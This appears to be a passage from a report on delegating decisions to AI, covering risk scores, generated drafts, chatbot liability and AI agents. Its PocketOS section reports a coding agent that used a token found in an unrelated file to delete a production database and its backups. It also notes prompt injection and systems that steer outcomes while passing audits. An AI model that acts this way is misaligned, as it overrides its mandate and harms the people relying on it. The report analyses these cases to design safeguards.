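| 15% | −200 | 100 |
| 25% | −600 | −100 |

The applicant at 15 per cent gets a loan only in the second case, although the model and the applicant's record are the same in both.

The formula can also be used to calculate the loss that would justify a given threshold. At a profit of 400, the lender's earlier threshold of 12 per cent makes sense if a default costs about 2,930. Every threshold implies a judgment about how bad one kind of error is relative to the other, even if nobody has worked it out. A court that jails everyone with at least a 20 per cent chance of reoffending treats one crime by a released person as four times as bad as jailing one person needlessly. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, therefore calls the choice of threshold normative rather than empirical.

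The lender's version includes only the lender's money. If a regulator also counted a benefit of 400 to each borrower who repays, the threshold would rise from 10 to 18 per cent. Including the harm that default does to borrowers would lower it again.

All this assumes that the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 10 in 100 people with a score of 10 per cent default. Few studies of criminal risk scores check this, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. Most report AUC, which measures how well a tool ranks people. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. One review of six pretrial tools found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. But doubling everyone's predicted probability would leave the AUC unchanged and put many more people above a fixed threshold.

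### The case against predictive optimisation

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) defines predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict individuals' futures and making decisions about them based on those predictions. The developer optimises the accuracy of the prediction, so the term covers the lender's default model but not its credit-limit optimiser. The paper argues that decisions made this way are illegitimate unless the developer can justify them. Wang and colleagues searched 387 reports, articles and web pages and picked eight important systems, including ones for lending, hiring and child protection. They found at least partial evidence of the same seven problems in all eight.

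The most basic problem is that an accurate prediction may not show what to do. A student may have a high predicted risk of dropping out because their family is moving to another city. Extra tutoring would not stop that student from leaving, but it could help one who is failing.

Suppose a welfare office has time to visit one of two families. In the first, a child's risk of serious harm is 40 per cent without a visit and 38 per cent with one. In the second, the risk is 20 per cent without a visit and 10 per cent with one. The first family has the higher risk score, but visiting the second would reduce the risk five times as much. A risk model estimates the risk without a visit. To estimate the risk with one, the office would need an experiment, or strong assumptions about why it visited some families and not others in the past.

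*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty with bail. Of the defendants who would be rearrested if released without cash bail, some would not be rearrested if the judge required it, while others would be rearrested anyway. A risk score does not distinguish between these two groups. It also misses people who would be rearrested only if cash bail were required. The paper proposes "triage scores", which combine the likely outcome of each possible decision with the value that people place on it.

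Past decisions can also distort predictions. Wang and colleagues cite a model that rated asthma patients as less likely to return to hospital. Hospitals had been sending these patients to intensive care, where better treatment lowered their risk. Relying on the model to withhold that care would have endangered them.

Another of the seven problems is that the model often predicts a substitute for what people care about. Courts want to prevent crime, but their data record arrests, which also depend on where the police patrol. Allegheny County wants to protect children from harm, but its model predicts whether the county will remove them from their homes. If staff have been too quick to remove children from poor families, a model that accurately predicts removals will repeat the mistake. The ACLU adds that the score can influence later removals, which are then used to judge whether the score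 was right.

These objections don't apply equally to every decision. A lender that refuses a loan can be certain the applicant won't default on it, so the probability of default is nearly all the lender needs to know for its own profit. A lender that uses the score to set interest rates has a bigger problem, because higher repayments may cause a default. Even with these faults, scoring may still be better than the alternative.

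### The comparison with judges

The usual alternative to a predictive model is a person's unaided judgement, which may be worse. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared a model with judges who decide whether to jail or release people awaiting trial. The comparison is difficult because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. But the courts assigned cases to judges at random, and some judges were more lenient than others, so the researchers could see how people behaved when a lenient judge released them and a strict one would have jailed them. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers ran simulations under a range of assumptions about how those defendants would have behaved.

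The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 per cent almost as often as those with a risk of 48 per cent. Stricter judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than starting with the riskiest. Judges also tended to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor. In the simulations, following the model could reduce crime (mainly missed court dates) by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime.

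That is a strong argument against simply going back to human judgement, but the figures are upper limits from a simulation in which courts follow the model. Jail also suits prediction, because a person in a cell can't skip bail, whatever jail does to their later life. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a study by Ben-Michael and colleagues in which a different tool, the widely used Public Safety Assessment (PSA), would have imposed cash bail unnecessarily more often than the judges did. The evidence supports testing each model against the people it would replace or advise, not a general preference for models or people.

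### How judges use risk scores

Judges usually see a defendant's risk score and then decide for themselves. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history to estimate the risks that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent crime. A separate local framework turns these estimates into a recommendation, so two counties can make different recommendations for a defendant with the same scores.

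The first randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, in Wisconsin, had 1,891 cases. It evaluated only one judge, according to *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), so it provides little evidence about judges in general. The judge followed the recommendation in 70 per cent of the cases where it was shown, but must have already agreed with it in some of them. The judge's error rates didn't differ significantly between cases with and without the recommendation.

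The trial that Imai and colleagues analyse is much larger, with 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. Judges decided from files, without a hearing, and for a random half of defendants the file included the PSA. Where the PSA recommended release without cash bail, judges agreed in about 20 per cent of cases when they didn't see it and about 28 per cent when they did. The recommendation therefore changed some decisions, but judges who saw it still usually demanded cash. Whether the effect was an improvement depends partly on values. Imai and colleagues estimate that decisions made with the PSA generally look better the more harm one thinks cash bail does.

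The influence of risk scores on decisions can also fade. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), which is mainly about college admissions, summarises Stevenson and Doleac's research on sentencing in Virginia. Higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores, and over time they used the scores less. Error rates alone can't show whether a judge who is lenient towards a 19-year-old is misjudging the risk or thinks that youth makes a person less to blame.

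Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on judges. So these judges seem to have kept their real authority, and buying a more accurate model might change little in their courts.

### How child-welfare workers use them

In Allegheny County, a high enough score triggers an investigation by default, which gives the score more influence over who is investigated. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared 11,802 reports from before and after the county introduced the software. The county investigated about 45 per cent of them in both periods, but it chose different families. Among families with scores above the default's threshold, the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

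A technical fault then provided an accidental test, because for some families the software displayed the wrong score. Staff investigated 66 per cent of all the cases it flagged for a default investigation, and 57 per cent of those it flagged by mistake. They could still look up the underlying records, and many had learned the job before the scores existed. Staff evidently noticed some of the errors, but more than half of the wrongly flagged families were investigated anyway. (A few of these may have deserved it for reasons outside the model.)

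The effect on racial disparities is more contested. The ACLU found that, under the county's policy, 33 per cent of Black households were "high risk", compared with 20 per cent of other households. This is partly because the software gives a whole household the score of its highest-scoring child. If a report concerns a five-year-old who scores 5, and a 15-year-old sibling scores 18, the family counts as high risk.

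*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) nevertheless found that racial disparities shrank once staff had the score. Before then, the county was 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child. The software reduced that gap by 3.3 points and the gap in removals from home by 1.7 points, or roughly half. Both effects were concentrated among high-risk reports, where the default usually applied.

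Both findings can be true, because a tool can flag Black families more often and still treat them more evenly than the staff did before. However, Vaithianathan helped develop software of this kind, and the study uses later removals to measure whether decisions improved, which the ACLU considers a poor standard.

Grimon and Mills avoided that weakness by using hospital records. They ran a randomised trial with 4,681 reports in another American county, where teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. The team could consult a similar score for some families, chosen at random, but was free to decide whatever the score. Children in those families had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams did not investigate more often overall.

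Surprisingly, the teams didn't investigate more of the high-scoring families. Notes from their meetings suggest that the score let them spend less time on a family's history and focus more on recent changes. They may also have considered where a visit would do the most good, which the score didn't measure. Using a simulation, Grimon and Mills estimate that a compulsory threshold would probably have produced worse results. Black children made up only 4 per cent of the sample, so the trial can't settle the dispute about race in Allegheny. The finding on injuries is the best evidence so far that a score can help when officials are free to disregard it.

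### The duty to explain a score

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, assessed her creditworthiness automatically. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that the agency hadn't given her the required information, and another asked the EU's Court of Justice what the agency had to do to comply.

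The Court answered in case C-203/22 in February 2025. According to its press release, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Giving them an algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. It may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the lender could write, "With 2,000 less in card debt, your estimated risk would have been 9 per cent instead of 15, and we would have approved the loan."

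A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's. National law can't impose a general rule denying customers access to trade secrets. According to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, the Vienna court that referred the case had thought the customer should get the data, the mathematical formula and the specific values behind her score. The Court's standard is whether the customer can understand the explanation, so she might learn more from one with less mathematics. Rijo reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court applied the judgment and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

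An explanation like the one about card debt leaves out the lender's threshold. The applicant at 15 per cent was refused partly because a default costs this lender 3,600, which no fact about the applicant would reveal. The threshold seems to be part of the "procedure and principles actually applied", so a complete answer should include it and the reason for it, though the press release doesn't address thresholds directly. Applicants might also read the example as advice. Moving a debt to a relative's name might improve the score without making the loan any safer.

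### Rules for scores

Organisations should have to justify what a model will predict before anyone builds it. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) suggests questions for documenting whether a predictive task is legitimate and the data are suitable. In child protection, a developer would have to explain why the model predicts removals from the home rather than injuries, which hospital records might show. The developer should also show that the planned action helps the people it is aimed at. Wang and colleagues would put this burden on developers and the organisations that use their models, which seems reasonable because outsiders rarely have the data to prove harm.

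The model also needs testing on the people it will score. According to Wang and colleagues, the rate of violent reoffending in some places that use the PSA is less than a tenth of the rate in its training data, so thresholds there led courts to detain too many people. Lenders find this harder to test, because they never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. One solution is to approve a small random sample of applicants just above the threshold. An applicant at 15 per cent costs the lender 200 on average, so a sample of 100 would cost about 20,000, a modest price for checking the 15 per cent estimate.

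An accountable body should set the threshold in public and state how much harm it assumed each kind of error would do. For a court system this could be a legislature or a judicial council, and for a lender it could be the board, answerable to the regulator. The PSA's separate local framework makes this easier, because a county can change its recommendations without changing the model. The body should see how many people each possible threshold would affect, and should reconsider its choice when the harm from errors changes. It should also decide what officials may do with the score. Requiring a supervisor's approval to override a default is itself a policy choice, and in Allegheny it seems to have mattered at least as much as the score.

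Auditors should compare errors between groups, using more than one measure. Suppose the lender's model gives every applicant either a 5 or a 20 per cent risk of default, and both figures match the actual default rates in each of two groups of 1,000 people. The lender refuses everyone with a 20 per cent risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants at 5% | 800 | 500 |
| Applicants at 20%, all refused | 200 | 500 |
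| Applicants who would repay | 920 | 875 |
| Of these, refused | 160 (17%) | 400 (46%) |

A given score corresponds to the same risk of default in both groups, yet reliable borrowers in group B are more than twice as likely to be refused. No recalculation can remove this conflict while the groups' default rates differ and the predictions remain imperfect. An audit that reported only calibration would miss the difference in refusals, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that studies of risk scores mostly use measures like calibration. The accountable body has to decide which difference it will tolerate, so the audit should report both calibration and the refusal rates for reliable borrowers in each group.

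Finally, people need reasons and a way to contest the outcome. Appeals take staff time, which Wang and colleagues point out reduces the savings that developers promise, so an organisation should include this cost when it decides whether to use a score. The reviewer should be able to correct the data and consider facts the model doesn't use. Those facts are especially important in Allegheny, where the ACLU objects that the model uses parts of a family's past that no one can change. If an applicant at 15 per cent has no errors in their data, their objection is to the threshold, so the body that set it should also hear complaints about it.

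## Content generation

When a model generates a letter or a piece of code, the person who signs, sends or runs it formally makes the whole decision. A prediction can trigger a loan refusal as soon as it crosses a threshold, but a draft letter has no effect until somebody sends it, and generated code has no effect until somebody runs it.

Real authority can still pass to the model in three ways. The model can select the facts and options that the reader sees, people can adopt its wording unchanged, or an organisation can let it answer someone directly who then relies on the answer. (A generated plan can also go straight to an agent that carries it out.)

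### Selecting what the reader sees

The lender's case summary settled an application by leaving out the medical bills that led to a bankruptcy. *Towards Selection as Power* (De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) calls this "selection power", which it defines as the capacity to influence outcomes by shaping the set of options, controlling which of them people see, and framing the reasons for each.

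In their notation, *Y* is the set of all permissible options and *S* is the subset that the system presents. If an officer could refuse a loan, approve it in full, approve a smaller amount, or first ask the applicant about the bankruptcy, *Y* has four members. If the summary offers only full approval or refusal, *S* has two, and an officer who would have asked a question may well refuse instead. An auditor who checked whether both options were lawful would find nothing wrong. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz use the term "cosmetic alignment" for systems that satisfy every requirement for logs, explanations and audits but still steer outcomes away from what the organisation intended.

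Their analysis assumes an AI agent that exploits any freedom it has to pursue its own objective. The lender's text generator has selection power even without such an objective, because a half-page summary of forty pages has to leave something out. A junior employee who wrote the summaries would have this power too, but a model that tends to omit the causes of bankruptcies would repeat the omission across the whole company, as a faulty rule repeats its error.

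Refusing to write something is also a form of selection, because users get help with some kinds of text and not others. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of the Swedish election, points out that a system may write a policy discussion but refuse to write a short persuasive post on the same subject.

There is some evidence that the suggestions a model selects strongly affect what people write. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,291 sessions in which people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. In some sessions, an assistant suggested mostly benefits or mostly harms as people typed. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic, such as addiction, multiplied the odds of that topic appearing in the post by 3.97. A topic that would otherwise appear in 20 per cent of posts would then appear in about 50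 per cent. The odds were still 1.65 times as high when the researchers counted only words people had written themselves.

Part of this correlation may arise because someone already writing about addiction will get more suggestions about it. But people with the critical assistant also wrote more about addiction and loneliness than people with no assistant, which is harder to explain this way. In 19 interviews, writers generally felt in control because they could reject any suggestion, although they had no control over which ideas the assistant suggested.

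### Writing with an opinionated model

An assistant that changes what people write might also change what they think. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, where 1,506 Americans wrote about the same question on social media. The researchers set GPT-3, an early large language model, to argue either for or against social media. People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as those without an assistant to argue that it is good for society, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction.

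In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of people who had used the favourable assistant thought social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. The average shift in views was small, at 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. Few people noticed the slant, and even among those who disagreed with their assistant, only 30 per cent thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

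*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two newer experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. On a five-point scale, those whose assistant favoured the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone. Views shifted even among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the suggested text. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect, so new information can't fully explain the result.

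In the second experiment, researchers recorded the views of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The views of people who wrote with the AI assistant moved towards its side, while the control group's did not. Warning people about the bias beforehand, or telling them about it afterwards, did not reduce the shift. The researchers measured only short-term effects.

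Warnings may work better when the persuasion is open. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with a ChatGPT instructed to change their minds. ChatGPT was less persuasive to people who had read that it was biased towards the other party. People may find it easier to resist an argument from a perceived opponent than an autocomplete suggestion.

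In the writing experiments, the researchers chose the slant, so the results don't show how slanted ordinary assistants are. The participants also wrote short posts and essays, whereas a loan officer has a file to check and rules to follow. But the results suggest that a drafting tool slanted towards refusal could influence the officer's opinion of an applicant as well as the letter.

### Adopting the wording unchanged

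People often leave a generated draft as it is. In the main study of *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs on three political proposals, then received AI versions to edit until the text reflected their own opinions. They changed the AI paragraph only 23 per cent of the time, mostly in minor ways, and preferred it to their own in 63 per cent of cases. Convenience is unlikely to explain these choices, since they had already written their own paragraphs.

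Readers who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI judged the writers of the AI versions to be more confident and more extreme in their views. Most writers had said they didn't want AI to make them seem more extreme. They approved the text anyway, perhaps because they didn't notice the difference or valued the clearer prose more.

Courts have had more serious trouble with unchecked text. On 22 October 2026 a US appeals court lifted an injunction against a Mississippi law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges, and sent the case to a different judge. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, reports that orders by the first judge, Henry Wingate, cited fabricated parties, invented quotations and a case that doesn't exist. Wingate had told Senator Chuck Grassley in October 2025 that a law clerk used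 the AI tool Perplexity to help draft an order in the case, and that the draft went out before the usual checks. Raw Story's *Todd Blanche reamed by Trump judge after using AI* (2026) covers a similar problem with a filing by the acting attorney general, which cited a nonexistent case. A federal judge thought the filing was probably AI-generated.

A misleading account of a real case would be much more likely to go unnoticed than an invented case, which is one of the easiest errors to catch because anyone can check whether the case exists.

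### A company that doubled its code

Software development shows what happens to review when AI makes drafting faster. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer using AI. The company reached the goal ten months later.

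| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise, which is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It doesn't show that human review was still working, since much of it had disappeared, or that review had been unnecessary. Developers undo a change only if they notice a problem and choose to act on it, so this measure can miss hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain, as He and colleagues also note. The study also wasn't a randomised experiment. They estimate that AI use by individual developers accounts for an increase of about 1.5 times, and the cause of the rest is uncertain.

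Reviewers don't seem to have treated AI code more leniently. Among changes by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review. The main problem was that the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. For every 100 pull requests before the increase, there were about 310 afterwards, and the number without human review rose from 11 to 99, roughly ninefold. In Aghion and Tirole's model, something similar happens when a superior has too many subordinates to pay attention to each.

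Public software projects also have gaps in review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by people working with AI were closed without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in projects at 224 organisations, the review rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for most of it.

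### Answering a customer directly

When a chatbot answers a customer, nobody at the company reads the text first. The leading example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. According to its answer, customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights at full price and applied in time. The airline refused because its policy didn't allow claims after travel.

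Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers. The chatbot's answer in this case had linked to the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

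Air Canada never explained how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a generative model, but the reasoning would apply equally to one that did. The airline's staff could still refuse the refund, but the chatbot's answer had already influenced Moffatt's decision to buy the tickets. Moffatt would not have flown at short notice at the full fare, so the transfer point was the purchase.

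In Moffatt v. Air Canada, the customer had a screenshot of the chatbot's wrong answer and a receipt for his flights. By contrast, someone who asks a lender's chatbot whether a past bankruptcy rules out a loan, and is wrongly told that it does, may never apply. The lender would then have no application or refusal on file, and the customer would have nothing to appeal. Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions, would be hard to use because the lender would not appear to have made a decision.

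### What labels can and can't do

The main new rules for generated content concern its origin. Under Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, the requirement has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems launched on or after that date, while providers of older systems had until 2 December to comply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes this four-month delay as a last-minute compromise between the three months Parliament wanted and the six favoured by the Commission and Council. Under the first draft of an accompanying voluntary code of practice, from December 2025, providers would combine several marking techniques because none was sufficient alone.

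Article 50(4) requires the organisations that use these systems to disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text published to inform people about matters of public interest. They don't have to disclose the text if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. The article doesn't specify how thorough the review must be, so a publisher could be tempted to have an editor glance at each text and omit the disclosure.

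China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require AI-generated content to carry a visible label and a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. Online platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden label. A provider may omit the visible label if the user accepts responsibility for labelling, but must then keep logs for at least six months.

These rules can help a voter who sees a fake video of a candidate. They do much less for the lender's officer, who asked for the summary and knows that a model wrote it. The participants in Röttger and colleagues' studies also knew which paragraph came from AI. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, some had to acknowledge a notice that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme or writing clearer. The notice had no reliable effect on how often they edited the AI text or preferred it to their own. Moffatt complained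 that the answer was wrong, and a label saying "AI-generated" would not have corrected it.

Some people say that labels make them more careful. In *Human or machine?*, a study of 60 people who edited translations, 93 per cent agreed that they check a text more closely if they believe AI produced it. This is self-reported, so it is weaker evidence than the edits Röttger and colleagues counted. A label may still be useful to someone whose job is to look for errors.

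### Rules for drafts

A named person should be responsible for any generated text that an organisation issues. Otherwise the organisation can blame the model, as Air Canada tried to do. Naming someone also lets a court hold that person to account. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge removed a California lawyer from a case over fictitious citations and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's legal costs.

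That lawyer had relied on false citations in three filings, so making a person responsible doesn't guarantee that they will check. They also need enough time. According to He and colleagues, companies should set targets for how much human review happens and how deep it goes, and decide in advance which changes don't need review. For a chatbot, the named person can't read every answer but can be responsible for its source material and testing. Where a mistake could cost customers money, it would be safer to show them the exact wording of the policy.

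Someone should check official documents against their sources before they are issued. For a draft court order, this means opening every cited case and confirming that it supports the point it is cited for. In a summary, each statement should link to the page it came from. Following the links catches false statements but misses omissions, because a missing fact has no link. To find omissions, the checker has to start from the file. The lender could list facts that every summary must include, such as the cause of a bankruptcy, and have officers read some complete files before they see the summaries.

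De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz propose further safeguards that would suit the lender. A separate system with fixed rules would list the options, so the model couldn't leave one out. The model would have to argue both for and against each option, and the options would appear in random order.

The lender could also measure how much the summaries affect decisions. Suppose two officers read the same 200 full files and disagree on 10. If disagreements rise to 26 when one officer reads only the summaries, the summaries are probably changing the outcome in a substantial number of cases. The lender would need to rotate the officers between full files and summaries, in case one is stricter.

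Finally, the organisation should keep the instructions given to the model, the sources it used, the original draft and the final version, with the name of whoever made each change. If a faulty instruction causes an error, the organisation can then find every other text that instruction affected. The record should also show whether the reviewer opened the sources, because a draft that went out unchanged may have been read and needed no edits. These records can contain sensitive personal data, so they need a deletion date. Software developers already keep much of this information, because their tools store past versions of the code and reviewers' comments. He and colleagues used such records to show how far human review had declined.

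## Autonomous execution by AI agents

In autonomous execution, an AI system pursues a goal through a series of actions that it chooses and carries out itself. With an AI agent, software carries out what the model writes, so nobody has to send or run it. Anthropic quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who defines an agent as a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

Suppose an officer tells the lender's agent to process application 1182. A program passes this goal to a language model, with a list of tools such as reading files, querying the credit bureau, sending email and making payments. Then the loop begins:

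1. The model writes a plan, perhaps to check the documents, then the credit record, and then make an offer.
2. It writes a request to use a tool, such as opening the applicant's payslip.
3. The program checks whether the agent may do this and, if so, does it.
4. The program adds the result, as text, to everything the model has already received.
5. The model processes the longer text and requests another tool, asks the officer a question, or finishes.

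The model only produces text, so an organisation can enforce limits in the program that runs the tools. If the program refuses a request, the request has no effect. This works less well if one of the tools is a general command line, because the agent can then do almost anything the computer can do.

Results reach the model as text in the same stream as the officer's instructions, so someone can hide commands in a web page or an applicant's email. This attack is called prompt injection, and Willison worries about it more than about agents doing accidental damage.

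The officer hands authority to the agent by giving it a goal and access to the tools. The agent also takes over a decision whenever it fills a gap in its instructions. Suppose the application form gives a monthly income of 3,400 and the payslip shows 2,900. The agent could use either figure, or ask. If it uses the lower one and the offer is too small for the applicant, the agent has decided the outcome, and the officer may never learn that there was a choice. Careful instructions reduce the number of gaps but can't remove them all. If every step could be specified in advance, a fixed rule would be enough and the officer wouldn't need an agent.

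### Permission and mandate

An agent's permission is what it can access, and its mandate is what someone asked it to do. The same distinction applies to employees, such as a cashier who can open the till but has no authority to take the money home. The table gives examples of both for the lender's agent while it processes application 1182.

| | Inside its mandate | Outside its mandate |
|---|---|---|
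| Inside its permission | Reading this applicant's payslip | Reading another customer's payslip, because its login opens every file |
| Outside its permission | Querying the credit bureau after its password has expired | Changing the lender's loss cap |

Giving an AI agent a login that opens every file is a risk. An expired password can also be a risk, because an agent that is blocked may look for another way to reach its goal. If its permissions are broad, it may find one that nobody intended.

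An agent's permissions are technical settings, so an organisation can list, test and enforce them. Its mandate is usually a sentence or two of ordinary language, with much left implied. No program can reliably determine whether "tidy up the project" includes deleting an old folder. When the permissions allow more than the mandate covers, the only protection is the agent's own choice of actions.

### The PocketOS deletion

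PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, on 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, which held the live data its customers relied on.

The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes. According to an article on bubbles.town, the agent's credentials didn't match, and it tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. For that it needed an access token, which works like a password for software, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. The token was meant for adding and removing web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting volumes in production. Railway didn't ask for confirmation,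 and it kept the backups on the same volume, so they were deleted too. The deletion took nine seconds and disrupted the business for 30 hours, according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

The agent was assigned a task in staging, but its permissions went beyond that task. It could read an unrelated file containing a working token, and because the token also worked in production, the agent had far more access than the task covered. Whoever created the token intended it for a narrow purpose, but nothing in Railway's system restricted it to that purpose.

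| Limit | What it would have done |
|---|---|
| A token valid only for web domains | Railway would have refused the deletion |
| A token valid only in staging | Railway would have refused to delete anything in production |
| File access restricted to the task | The agent would not have found this token |
| A person's approval for every deletion | Stopped it, if the person noticed which volume it was |
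| Deletion after a delay | Left time to cancel |
| Backups stored elsewhere | Let PocketOS restore recent data itself |

A narrower token would have been the best of these, because it works regardless of what the agent does or whether anyone is watching. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, and extended its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours. The recovery reduced the permanent loss, but customers had still lost 30 hours.

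In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane, the founder of PocketOS, blames Cursor's agent, Railway's interface and the AI industry's marketing. That seems fair, and a better agent would have stopped at the mismatch and asked. But a company can check in advance what a token allows, and it has no comparable way to check what an agent will do when a task goes wrong.

Crane also says that the agent "confessed in writing". A model generated this confession after the event, and it may or may not describe the real cause. The record of the commands Railway received is much better evidence.

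### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng and colleagues, sorts agents into five levels by what the user still has to do. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these levels to classify companies' own agents by risk.

| Level | User's role | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs every action |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and act, and the user can take over at any point |
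| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads but asks for the user's expertise and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user when it fails or when a risky action needs approval |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can read the logs or switch it off |

For Feng and colleagues, the "consultant" is the user, and the agent is in charge of the work. On a scale in the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), however, the "consultant" is the AI system, which acts only when a person calls on it.

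Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels apply to a single decision, whereas these five describe how a person and an agent share a whole task. One agent can therefore operate at several levels. For example, the lender's officer might be an observer while the agent collects documents and an approver when it sends money.

At level 4, whoever lists the actions that need approval holds most of the authority. If the lender's list includes payments above 5,000 but not refusals, the agent can reject applicants without a person's approval, even though the lender can truthfully say that a person approves its large loans. Feng and colleagues leave open how to keep users from losing interest and giving meaningless approvals.

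Level 3 seems better suited to gaps in the instructions. If the agent asks which income figure to use, the officer can decide before the choice affects anything else, whereas an officer who only approves the finished offer would have to notice the discrepancy on their own.

### How much freedom users give

Experienced users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. In Anthropic's data, users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5 per cent of its turns, and more experienced users in about 9 per cent. Anthropic attributes this to people no longer checking each step and instead watching the work as a whole, ready to step in.

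That is plausible but hard to prove. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. Claude Code also required manual approval by default, so new users started with it regardless of preference. Not all interruptions are safety checks. In about a third, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17 per cent they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

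Claude Code also stops by itself to ask questions. On the most complex tasks it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35 per cent of all its stops it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11 per cent it asked for approval or confirmation. These questions return some decisions to the user, though Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be asking at the right moments. The credential mismatch at PocketOS, for example, would have been a good moment for an agent to ask.

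Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from software that other organisations had built on its models. About 80 per cent came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73 per cent seemed to involve a person in some way. That share was 67 per cent for complex tasks and 87 per cent for tasks of minimal complexity. Claude classified the calls and sometimes detected a person where there was none, so the true rates of involvement are probably lower.

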